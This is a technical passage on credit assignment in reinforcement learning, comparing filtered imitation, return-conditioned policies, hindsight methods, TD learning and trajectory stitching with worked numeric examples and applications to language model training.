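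Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, showed that this procedure combines two operations. It first averages the policies for all the goals, because the relabelled data no longer show which goal the agent was pursuing. It then multiplies the averaged policy by Q for each goal. The multiplication improves the policy for the reasons given above, but the averaging can worsen it by more than that. In their example with one state and two goals, one round lowers the agent's performance by about 13 percent.

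The loss is easier to trace in a smaller case, where an agent pulls a left or a right lever to light a red or a blue lamp. The left lever lights the red lamp 60% of the time and the blue lamp otherwise, and the right lever does the reverse. The agent pulls the better lever for its goal 90% of the time, so it lights the intended lamp with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. If both goals are equally common, the pooled data contain equal numbers of left and right pulls. Of the attempts that lit the red lamp, 60% used the left lever, so the new policy for red pulls left only 60% of the time. Its success rate falls to 0.52 and stays there after a second round.

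Russo's theorem still holds here. With the goals ignored, the policy that generated the pooled data pulled each lever half the time and lit the red lamp at a rate of 0.5, so 0.52 is an improvement on that policy. It is worse only than the 0.58 achieved by the policy the agent was following for red. If the trainer had kept the attempts for the two goals separate, a round would have raised the success rate for red to about 0.586.

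Pooling goals does harm when they share states but need different actions in them. If the goals take the agent through different states, there is nothing to average, and if they require similar actions, pooling can help by reducing noise. With a single goal the problem disappears, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that repeated rounds with exact updates then reach the optimal policy. The key-and-door task has a single goal, and so does training a language model on its own correct answers, since the question is part of the state.

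Their remedy for several goals is to train a second policy that imitates all the data without knowing the goal, and to divide the first policy by it. This ratio recovers Q up to a constant, and the agent multiplies its existing policy for each goal by it. On a set of standard goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement from this correction was only 3 percent. It was 149 percent when they skewed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, and 62 percent when they skewed them so that some goals were. They suggest that the standard tasks may be accidentally easy for plain relabelling, because the data in those tasks are close to evenly spread.

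## Rewards earned by luck

When every attempt either passes or fails, exact imitation of the successes cannot lower the success rate. Many tasks have graded rewards, so a trainer who wants to imitate the good attempts has to choose the minimum return that counts as good. If returns depend partly on chance, a high minimum can select the lucky attempts.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 10. The second gives 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. Suppose that a policy takes each action half the time, and that the trainer collects 2,000 attempts and keeps those that returned more than 50. About ten attempts pass, and all of them took the second action. A policy that copies them always takes the second action, which lowers the average return from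 5.5 to 1. More data does not remove this bias. With two million attempts, about ten thousand would pass, and all of them would still have taken the second action.

The policy gradient weights each of the 2,000 attempts by its return. The thousand gambles have a total weight of about 1,000 and the thousand safe choices have 10,000, so the update favours the safe action. In a small batch, luck can still reverse this. With five attempts at each action, there is about a 5% chance that a gamble pays off and the update favours gambling. Luck averages out as the batch grows. With a thousand attempts at each, the update would favour gambling only if the gamble paid off more than 100 times instead of the expected ten.

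This bias, like the ceiling under a fixed pass mark, comes from the mark rather than from copying. REINFORCE would also learn to gamble if the trainer gave it a reward of 1 for any return above 50 and 0 for the rest. Imitation that weights each attempt by its return would instead favor the safe action, raising its probability from 50% to 91% in one exact round.

### Models conditioned on return

A trainer can also keep every attempt and tell the model how each one turned out. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) did this with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. At each step of a recorded trajectory, the network receives the states and actions so far, along with the return collected over the rest of the trajectory, and learns to predict the action that came next. After training, the user enters a desired return and carries out the actions the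 network predicts. The method is behaviour cloning with the return as an extra input, and bad attempts are useful too, as examples of how to get a low return.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, Bayes' rule gives the policy that the network learns for a desired return R:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

The formula has the same form as the success-conditioned policy, with the probability of getting exactly R in place of the probability of success. It does not include the action's average return. In the example with the gamble, a user who asks for 100 gets a policy that always gambles. In practice, users generally set the initial target above the theoretical maximum return, as *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes.

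Chen and colleagues wrote that their model "simply outputs the optimal actions". On Atari games, simulated robots and a key-and-door task, it matched or exceeded the best methods of the time for learning from recorded data without a model of the environment. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (*You Can't Count on Luck*, 2022) point out that most benchmarks of this kind are deterministic or nearly so. In a deterministic task, an agent can safely copy a sequence of actions that earned a high return once, because the same actions will earn it again.

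One example is a task with a single choice among three actions, which the recorded policy took equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1 and is worse on average. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model imitates the attempts that returned 1, which are all of the safe ones and half of those that took the first gamble. It therefore gambles a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the safe action guarantees 1. The losing gambles are evidence against gambling, but they don't affect what the model does when asked for 1 because they ended in a different return.

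### Which goals a conditioned policy can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues proved a condition for when asking for an outcome works. They call a goal z consistently achievable if a policy conditioned on z always reaches it. This is the case if and only if, at every step,

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

The left side is the probability of the next state after a given history, and the right side is the same probability among only the recorded attempts that ended in z. If the two differ, the selected attempts were luckier than attempts usually are. The first gamble wins half the time, but it won in every attempt that returned 1, so a return of 1 fails the test.

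The theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit and a policy that conditions on the whole history. Paster and colleagues added the last assumption after Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to the first version.

Imitation can help even when success in a task fails the test. Success in the key-and-door task fails it because the door was unlocked in every successful attempt without the key, but one round of imitation raised the success rate from 50% to 85%.

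Paster and colleagues also proposed a remedy called ESPER. A neural network first sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help to predict how the environment responded. ESPER then labels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster, rather than its own return, and trains a policy conditioned on that label. In the gambling task, the network can put each action in its own cluster. A winning gamble then has the label −2.5 instead of 1, and only the safe action has the label 1.

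They compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns deliberately cautious action values from recorded data. They used three tasks:

- **Gambling**, with 100,000 steps from a policy that chose at random.
- **Connect Four**, against an opponent that plays perfectly except that it leaves the rightmost column unblocked 20% of the time. The agent moves first and can force a win. Half of the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only stacked pieces on the right and hoped.
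- **2048**, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, cut short so that the agent earns 1 for making a 128 tile. The data mixed a trained player with a random one.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*Average return over three training runs, at the best target return. The maximum is 1 in every task.*

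The gambling result is close to the calculated −0.17, given the spread between runs. The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful. The paper's text puts it at no more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24, so return conditioning may have done worse than CQL there, not better. In the game 2048, increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of the five million recorded frames did not improve the return-conditioned model, as expected if its error is a bias.

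Yang and colleagues impose a similar requirement differently. They condition the policy on a learned summary of the future, and train the summary to carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action provide. They prove that if this constraint holds exactly, the return predicted for a summary equals the return the policy achieves when conditioned on it. In a simulated walk across slippery ice, their method and the Decision Transformer did about equally well on good data. On the worst data, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain behaviour cloning, while their method still learned a reasonable policy.

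Yang and colleagues also tested a slot machine with two arms. In one version, the better arm pays 90% of the time and the other pays 10%, but the recorded policy pulled the better arm only 10% of the time. Each arm therefore supplies half of the wins, so a policy that imitates the wins pulls each arm half the time. They call this highly suboptimal, and their own method found the better arm from 1,000 pulls. But imitation still raises the win rate from 18% to 50%, and a second round on fresh attempts would raise it to 82%.

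### When a pass mark helps and when it hurts

Russo answers these criticisms by separating imitation from the choice of what to imitate. He calls a label faithful if an attempt's chance of counting as a success equals its score. His guarantee that exact imitation does no harm applies to such labels. Lucky attempts still enter the training data, but only in proportion to what the action earns on average. He attributes the damage to success criteria that differ from the real objective, such as a pass mark.

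A pass mark can also do better than a faithful label. For any state, Russo compares the gains from one round under the two criteria, counting only the choice made in that state:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the pass mark}}{\text{gain with the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}} \times \mathrm{Corr}(A, \tilde A)$$

I is the action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action changes the chance of success, and A is the advantage. The versions with a tilde use the chance of passing in place of the expected return. The square root is large when the pass mark separates the actions more sharply than the returns do. The correlation is high when the actions that pass more often also have higher average returns, and negative when they have lower average returns.

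Russo's example is a slot machine with 100 arms. One arm pays 0.9 on average, and its payments are rarely far from that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payments cluster near 0 and 1. The old policy pulls every arm equally often. In the table, those 99 arms all have the same payment distribution (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5), whereas in Russo's example their distributions vary around this shape.

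| What counts as success | Special arm succeeds | Ordinary arm succeeds | New probability of the special arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Payment above 0.9 | 58% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

*The special arm starts with a probability of 1%.*

A threshold of 0.8 works better than the faithful label because the special arm's rewards nearly always pass it and most rewards from the ordinary arms do not. With a threshold above about 0.97, the ordinary arms pass more often than the special arm, because only their erratic rewards reach that high. Imitation then leads to the special arm being chosen less often, even though it is the best, and repeated rounds would eliminate it.

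Even the popular rule of keeping the top tenth of attempts would do harm here, because it would put the cutoff at about 0.98 and lower the probability of the special arm from 1% to 0.8%. How strict a filter can safely be therefore depends on how erratic the rewards are, which a trainer cannot judge from the scores of the best attempts alone.

### Whether the reward would have come anyway

Even when luck only adds noise, it can slow learning, because REINFORCE needs many other attempts to cancel the effect of a lucky success without the key. A method could avoid some of this noise if it could estimate how much the choice contributed to the reward.

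Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, turn the question in their title into a number. For an action a in state s and a later rewarding outcome u, they define the contribution coefficient

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

The coefficient compares how often the agent takes the action in attempts that reach the outcome with how often it takes the action overall. A positive coefficient means the action made the outcome more likely, and zero means it made no difference. In the hall, the agent fetches the key half the time overall and in 80% of successes, so the coefficient is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6 for fetching the key and −0.6 for going straight to the door.

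When filtered imitation fits the successes exactly, it moves the policy by these same ratios. COCOA, the method of Meulemans and colleagues, applies them to individual attempts. After each reward, it updates every available action, including those the agent did not take. Any success then moves the hall parameter by +0.3, even a lucky one without the key. The average movement is still 0.15 per attempt, but the variance falls to 0.0225, compared with 0.04 for REINFORCE with a baseline and 0.1025 without one.

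COCOA extends hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019. The older method uses the later state, rather than the reward, as the outcome, which can undo its advantage over plain REINFORCE. If the state at the door includes whether the agent holds the key, the state reveals the earlier choice with certainty. The coefficients become +1 and −1, and the update is again the ±0.5 of plain REINFORCE. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this happens whenever each sequence of actions leads to a different state. This is true of text, because different word choices always produce different texts.

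The test environment is a track where the agent can pick up a key at the start, then passes apples of varying value, and finally needs the key to open a door to a treasure. With 100 steps between key and door and the exact coefficients supplied, COCOA learned to fetch the key almost at once, while the state-based method did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned fastest when it had to estimate the coefficients itself. It can assign the key zero credit for the apples, whereas a value function has to predict the apples and the treasure together. COCOA estimates the coefficients with a network that predicts the action from the outcome, and errors in that network bias the update. If an apple is worth exactly as much as the treasure, a version that identifies outcomes only by their reward does noticeably worse.

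COCOA averages over luck, whereas *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) accounts for the luck in each attempt by using a baseline that depends on later events. Suppose the baseline in the hall takes into account whether the door was left unlocked. On an unlocked day the agent succeeds 80% of the time with or without the key, so the baseline is 0.8 and a success counts for only +0.2. On a locked day the baseline is 0.4, and a success with the key counts for +0.6. Averaged over the unlocked days, the choice in the hall gets no credit, which is right, since the key made no difference. The baseline must not contain information about the agent's actions. If it depended on whether the door had opened, it would equal the return every time, and the agent would learn nothing.

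Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, claim that all of these methods still confuse skill with luck. In their test case, the agent's first action selects one of two branches. The reward is 1 or 0, decided by the agent's last action on the skill branch and by a coin flip on the luck branch. They require that the first action get more credit after a success on the skill branch than after one on the luck branch. However, an agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average on either branch, so choosing the skill branch has zero advantage. Zero is the correct value for the next policy-gradient step, because the skill branch becomes better only once the agent has learned the last action. Li and colleagues want credit to measure what an action contributed to one particular outcome, which can differ from what the policy would gain now by taking that action more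 often. Their method learned faster than the others, but they tested it only on three small tasks.

### Luck in text generation

When a language model writes an answer without outside help, every transition is deterministic. Conditioning on success therefore cannot change the transition probabilities, so the condition of Paster and colleagues holds. If the checker also always gives the same answer the same score, the only randomness comes from the model.

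When the grader is noisy, answers can again earn high rewards by luck. Suppose a grader always gives plain answers 0.7 and gives padded answers 1 or 0 with equal probability. With a pass mark of 0.8, only padded answers pass, although they score only 0.5 on average. Averaging four grades per answer reduces the share of padded answers that pass from one half to one in sixteen, but plain answers still fail unless the trainer also lowers the pass mark.

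Tools and users also respond unpredictably. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes agent tasks that run for 10 to more than 100 turns, in which the next state depends on how a tool or web page responds. Successful attempts at such tasks contain too few examples of things going wrong, which matters when the model fits them imperfectly.

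Suppose that a search tool times out half the time, and that the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts when the tool works and 10% when it does not. Only 10% of the successful attempts used for training then include a timeout, but the trained agent will face one in half its tasks. Timeouts are therefore five times as common in use as in the training data. Russo's limit on the loss from an imperfect fit grows with the square root of this ratio, so a fitting error that could lower the success rate by at most 10 percentage points in plain text generation could lower it by up to 22 here.

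Hindsight methods for agents are meant to find the decisive steps in such attempts. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, shows the model the outcome and measures which of its actions then become more probable. This approach is limited when the log omits something that affected the result. Zhang constructs a case in which the agent's action always happens to match a hidden condition, such as whether a server is up, and the reward is always 1. The log would be the same whether the action helped or hurt. A trainer could find out which by restoring the environment to the same state and trying both actions, but this is rarely possible with a live website or a human user.

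## Reaching a rewarded state by a route that was never rewarded

Filtered imitation needs a good attempt to copy, but a log may contain every step of an excellent route scattered over several attempts, none of which followed the whole route. The objector in the 2023 exchange had such cases in mind when requiring that reward in a state make the policy more likely to reach that state by any path. Methods that learn action values can sometimes meet this requirement, because they update the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next.

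### Learning from the next estimate

To estimate V by the Monte Carlo method, a trainer waits for the attempt to end and then moves the estimate for each visited state towards the return G. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the estimate after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The quantity in brackets, the TD error, is the difference between the estimate before the step and the estimate one step later, when the agent has seen one more reward and state. Using one learned estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. The TD target is available immediately, whereas the Monte Carlo target requires the whole episode (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

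Suppose the value estimates in the key-and-door task are correct, at 0.5 for the hall and 0.8 for the door with the key, and α is 0.1. The agent fetches the key and reaches the door, but then wanders off and fails. Monte Carlo lowers the hall's value to 0.45 because the attempt failed. TD learning raises it to 0.53 when the agent reaches the door with the key, and the failure then lowers only the value of the state in which the agent made its mistake. REINFORCE with a baseline makes fetching the key less likely after this attempt. An actor-critic method that weights the action by the TD error makes it more likely, because the weight is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the action's advantage.

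Q-learning applies the same idea to action values:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

A related method, SARSA, replaces the maximum with the Q of the action that the agent actually took next. SARSA estimates how well the agent does if it carries on as before, while Q-learning estimates how well it would do if it chose the best action from then on. For fetching the key, SARSA's estimate is 0.8 and Q-learning's is 1, because the maximum leaves out the agent's habit of walking away from a door it could open. Q-learning can therefore learn about good behaviour from the attempts of a worse policy, which researchers call off-policy learning.

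### Five states and three attempts

The objector illustrated credit by state with an example of five states, in which s3 gives a high reward, s4 a medium one and s5 a low one. Let the rewards be 10, 5 and 1, which the agent receives on arrival. The log contains three attempts:

- s2 → s3, for a reward of 10
- s1 → s4, for a reward of 5
- s1 → s2 → s5, for a reward of 1

The agent now starts in s1. The best route is s1 → s2 → s3, but no attempt in the log took it.

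Q-learning gives the move from s2 to s3 a value of 10 and the move from s2 to s5 a value of 1. The move from s1 to s2 earns no reward, so its value is the larger of the two, 10. This is higher than the 5 for going to s4, so the agent goes to s2 and then to s3. If the trainer processes the third attempt first, the value of s2 is still zero at that point, and the move from s1 to s2 gets its value of 10 on a second pass through the log.

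Whole-trajectory returns lead to the opposite choice. The only attempt that went from s1 to s2 had a return of 1, and the attempt that went from s1 to s4 had a return of 5. A filter that keeps attempts with a return of at least 5 trains the policy to go from s2 to s3 but also from s1 to s4, so the policy never reaches s2, where it has learned the right action.

| Estimate used in s1 | Going to s2 | Going to s4 | Choice |
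|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the attempt that took the move | 1 | 5 | s4 |
| Average outcome from the next state | 5.5 | 5 | s2 |
| Best outcome from the next state (Q-learning) | 10 | 5 | s2 |

The middle row describes a critic that averages returns. Two attempts passed through s2 and earned 10 and 1, so the value of s2 is 5.5, just above the value of s4. A second recorded move from s2 to s5 would lower the average to 4 and reverse the choice. An actor-critic method can recover from this because the value of s2 under the new policy rises towards 10 as the policy learns to go from s2 to s3.

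### Catching up with fresh attempts

The fixed log makes imitation look worse than it often is. Suppose instead that the agent keeps making new attempts from s1 and at first chooses each move with a probability of 50%. A quarter of these first attempts then follow the best route. The table shows what happens if the trainer weights each attempt by its reward, trains the agent to imitate the weighted attempts exactly, and repeats.

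| Round | Probability of s1 → s2 | Probability of s2 → s3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 5.25 |
| 1 | 52% | 91% | 7.19 |
| 2 | 67% | 99% | 8.28 |
| 3 | 80% | 99.9% | 8.99 |
| 5 | 94% | over 99.9% | 9.71 |

The policy has to learn what to do in s2 before going to s2 looks clearly better than going to s4. If the agent had begun by choosing s3 from s2 only 30% of the time, the probability of going to s2 would first fall to 43% and then recover to 55% in the second round. REINFORCE behaves similarly. Its expected initial update is nine times as large in s2 as in s1, and the update in s1 grows once the choice in s2 improves. With a fixed pass mark of 5, the policy would go to s2 only a third of the time, because 5 and 10 both pass.

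New attempts help only if the policy still tries the relevant moves. A policy that has copied the filtered log exactly always goes from s1 to s4, so it never finds the better route. The number of attempts needed to produce a whole route by chance also grows quickly with the route's length. If a route has five parts and the policy produces each with a probability of one in ten, it takes about 100,000 attempts to produce all five together.

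### When nobody has tried the action

The objector's example answered a doubt that the defender had raised earlier. If we add a sixth state, s6, with an action that leads directly to s3, and the agent has never tried that action, a table of Q-values holds only the initial guess for it, whatever reward the agent has collected in s3 by other routes. REINFORCE and filtered imitation have no information about the action either. Once the agent tries it, all three methods make it more likely, and the defender saw no reason why the update would necessarily be larger for Q-learning.

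A critic that learns V instead of Q gives s3 a high value, but the agent still has no record of which action in s6 leads there. The defender also pointed out that using such a critic assumes reward depends on the state and not on the path to it. If s3 gave a reward only when the agent arrived from s2, the description of s3 would have to include where the agent came from, and the two routes would end in different states.

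Whether reward in a state makes the policy more likely to reach that state in general, including by routes that were never rewarded, depends only partly on the choice between Q-learning and imitation. Learning also requires information that connects those routes to the state. Recorded attempts provide it if they share a state and include the transitions into and out of it. If an action is untried, a learned model of the environment can predict where it leads. A neural network may also give a good value to an unfamiliar state and action because they resemble familiar ones, but this depends on the network and what it has learned.

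### Recombination from recorded attempts

Researchers call joining recorded attempts "stitching". *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three abilities that go by this name: picking out a good path that is rare in the data, repeatedly improving a policy beyond the one that produced the data, and connecting states that never occur in the same attempt. The averaging critic in the example has the third ability, since it connects s1 with s3. Q-learning has both the second and the third.

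Policies conditioned on return lack the third ability even with unlimited data. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that such a policy falls short of the return requested by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

Here H is the number of steps, and ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result. α is the smallest probability, over the possible starting states, that a recorded attempt from that state earned the requested return. The guarantee also requires the user to lower the requested return as rewards arrive. In a deterministic task ε is zero, so the shortfall is also zero as long as α is not. In the five-state example, α is zero for a request of 10 from s1, because the highest return recorded from s1 is 5. Requesting 5 leads to s4. Brandfonbrener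 and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which two sources of data cover different halves of the best route, so collecting more data from both never produces the whole route.

A good attempt can also be possible but extremely rare. Another of their examples has four states and no randomness in the environment. With H steps, finding a request that makes the policy prefer the better first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts, or about ten billion for 20 steps. A value-based method only needs data that includes each transition.

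Requesting a return higher than any in the data does not reliably improve performance. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance can peak near the best recorded return and then fall sharply as the requested return rises. The Decision Transformer was more stable than RvS, a simpler return-conditioned network, apparently because it could ignore an unfamiliar requested return. When they merged the return and the state into one input, so that the Decision Transformer could not ignore the return, its performance became unstable too.

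Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested recombination with a point that moves around a walled space. In the easy version, some recorded attempts go up from the start, and others begin at the left and go to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because it bases its actions on the whole history, and every recorded attempt from the start continued to the top. The hard version added attempts that leave the start and head right. RvS then did no better than imitating the highest-scoring attempts. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common action until it happened to reach a state from which the data led to the goal. One of the two value-based methods, TD3+BC, also struggled in the hard version.

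Ghugare and colleagues built mazes in which separate policies each collected data in their own region, then tested the Decision Transformer and RvS on routes between regions. Both did poorly. Ten times as much data hardly improved the Decision Transformer, and extra layers had no effect. More data from the same policies adds routes within regions but none between them.

They also found that the mazes in D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data, do not test recombination as well as intended, because most of the test pairs of start and goal already occur together in the training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had reported a large lead for value-based methods on D4RL's ant mazes and attributed it partly to recombination. The lead may instead come from the first of the three abilities, selecting good paths that are rare in the data.

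### Recombination by larger networks

Parts of two attempts can be recombined exactly only if both attempts pass through the same state, which seldom happens outside small examples. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compare an ant on a sheet of paper with a fly in a room. The ant's path crosses itself far more often. They asked whether TD learning still has an advantage when a network must judge which states are similar.

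In their experiment, an agent picks up boxes on a grid and carries them to targets. In one task, the agent trains on moves between neighbouring quarters of the grid and is tested on a move to the diagonally opposite quarter. A TD method solved this almost perfectly with one box, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the diagonal move than in training. With four boxes, even the TD method failed every test. The agent tended to carry one box diagonally too early, which produced an arrangement it had never encountered in training.

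In the other task, some boxes are already on their targets during training, but none are in the test. The gap between training and test performance was small for most methods, including Monte Carlo ones. One Monte Carlo method did well in the test even when it had to move four boxes after practising with three. Larger networks narrowed the gap further for both TD and Monte Carlo methods, and made more difference than the choice between the two.

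This seems to conflict with the finding that extra layers did not help the Decision Transformer, but the experiments differ in two important ways. Ghugare and colleagues trained policies to copy actions from a fixed log. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained critics, which estimate how good each action is for reaching a goal, and collected 500 million new steps during training. Their result shows that recombination does not require bootstrapping, but it leaves open whether filtered imitation would recombine attempts equally well, and they tested only a simple grid.

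### The faults of bootstrapping

Taking the maximum over uncertain estimates produces values that are too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 6.5, and Q-learning passes this figure back to the previous state. If this happens at each of ten steps, the value at the first step will be about 15 too high. An agent that continues to act can discover the error by trying the action, but an agent that learns from a fixed log cannot. *ASTRO* (2025), a method for joining recorded attempts, lists overestimation as one of two persistent problems of learning from recorded data. The other is distribution shift, which arises when the learned policy leads to situations that the data do not cover.

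Errors also accumulate in updates that don't take a maximum, because each estimate is calculated from the next one and includes its error. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this effect with a combination-lock task. The agent has to choose the correct one of two actions in each of a long row of states, and any mistake sends it back to the beginning. They compared ordinary one-step updates with updates that add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. In a lock with 512 states, the 64-step updates reduce the chain of estimates from about 512 links to 8. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, performance deteriorated faster with one-step updates.

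"Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable" reports a similar problem in simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely at arranging eight cubes. One of them was behaviour cloning, so the result does not favour plain copying. Using a network with 591 million parameters did not solve the problem either. Shortening the horizon improved performance substantially, and the best results came from the paper's own method, SHARSA, which combines behaviour cloning with SARSA.

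In the five-state example, using two recorded steps before each estimate misses the route to s3 again, because the update for s1 → s2 uses the reward of 1 that the agent collected in s5. Using more recorded steps reduces the accumulated error but makes the estimates depend more on the old policy's mistakes. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, argue that no fixed number of steps suits a whole trajectory. Their method adjusts the balance automatically, and on long robot tasks it outperformed earlier ways of shortening the horizon.

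Networks also seem to generalise worse from TD updates than from supervised learning. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) finds this when it compares the two on the same data and the same final targets. One likely reason is that TD targets change during training, since they depend on the network being trained.

### Where imitation holds its own

These faults help explain why imitation often does well when the data already contain good complete attempts. In *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering*, Attarian, Ruan and colleagues (2026) adapted a robot model to new household tasks in simulation. With 500 successful attempts per task, fine-tuning on the successes improved the model about as much as training a critic on the same attempts and using it to guide the model's actions. Critics did better only when they could also learn from failures, which the fine-tuning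 discarded. On fixed data, bootstrapped critics were no better than Monte Carlo critics, so the advantage did not come from TD learning recombining parts of different attempts. A bootstrapped method did perform very well when the robot collected new attempts during training.

The game StarCraft II is a harder test. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on 1.4 million recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings, so the data were already filtered by the skill of the player, though not by the result of the game. No method that learned a Q-function beat behaviour cloning on these games, nor did any return-conditioned method, and some could not win a single game against the weakest opponent. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so most of them never occur in the data and a Q-function has to extrapolate their values.

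Their best agents did use a value function, but it estimated how well the human players would do from each position, and the agents used it to improve on the players' policy only once. This value function corresponds to the averaging critic in the five-state example, and it can show that a position is promising without estimating what the best of 10²⁶ actions would earn. These agents won 90% of their games against an earlier agent that DeepMind had trained by behaviour cloning.

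The amount of data also matters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer outperformed value-based methods on a D4RL robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, but the value-based methods improved with 5,000. On most of the other D4RL data they tested, value-based methods did better than both filtered imitation and return conditioning. Kumar and colleagues (2022), cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that value-based methods can beat the Decision Transformer when a task requires recombination.

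### Copying routes that no attempt followed

A trainer can also recombine the attempts before imitating them. Ghugare and colleagues did this by extending the relabelling used for agents with several goals. They took the goal from a state that another attempt reached after passing close by, rather than from a state that the same attempt reached. In the five-state example, the move from s1 to s2 becomes a demonstration of how to reach s3, because another attempt went from s2 to s3. This improved RvS on five of six maze tasks, and across ten environments it raised performance by up to a factor of 2.5. The policy still learns by ordinary imitation, but the trainer needs a way to tell which states are close.

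Other methods get the connections from a learned model. ASTRO predicts the effects of actions to construct joined trajectories that the environment would allow. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects states in a graph. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) uses TD learning to train a model of which states the agent could reach later. Because TD learning bootstraps, the model can recombine recorded attempts and predict states beyond the end of any one of them. These states become goals for a policy that learns its actions by behaviour cloning.

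*Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (Asadulaev, Djuhera et al., 2026) applies the idea to language models that act in environments such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated web shop. If two attempts reach the same state, the algorithm joins the best beginning to the best ending, runs the combined route to check that it works, and can then train the model to reproduce it. It values a state by the best known successful continuation, so a poor attempt through that state does not lower its value. Q-learning takes a maximum for the same reason.

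They also show how ordinary training can lose the parts of a better solution. Suppose a problem has two successful approaches, A and B, each used in 30% of attempts, and combining them would work better. Training might raise A to 90% and let B fall to 5%, which increases the success rate from 60% to 95%. But the chance that a batch of twenty attempts includes B drops from over 99.9% to 64%, although no attempt has shown that B is worse.

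Asadulaev and colleagues' method beat the strongest on-policy alternatives by up to 16 percentage points. Those alternatives update only from complete attempts by the current policy, so the comparison does not show how the method would perform against Q-learning. The method also requires a deterministic environment that the trainer can reset to an earlier state. The model sees only the problem and the current state of the environment, not the steps that led there, so that different attempts can reach the same state. In ordinary text generation, two answers that have diverged never reach the same state again.

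## How credit is assigned when language models are trained

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the possible answers to a question as a tree, because a language model's state is the text so far and the model can only add tokens to it. Two answers that differ in one token stay on separate branches after that token, even if the rest of the wording is identical.

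Bootstrapping from a table of values gains nothing on a tree. All recorded attempts that reach a given text share the same beginning, so TD learning would converge to the same averages as the Monte Carlo method, and Q-learning would converge to the best outcome recorded after that exact beginning. In the five-state example, the best route joined an attempt that went from s1 to s2 with another that began in s2. If the states were texts, "s2 after s1" and "s2 at the start" would be different texts, so the reward of 10 would never propagate to the first.

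Recombination in text therefore has to come from how the network generalises. Suppose one attempt reduces a problem to a quadratic equation by a neat argument but solves the equation wrongly, while another reaches a similar equation clumsily and solves it correctly. A table stores the two texts as unrelated entries, so learning about one doesn't affect the other. A network may produce similar outputs for both, so training that makes the correct solution more likely after the clumsy argument also makes it more likely after the neat one. Both a policy trained by copying and a critic can generalise in this way.

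### One answer under several methods

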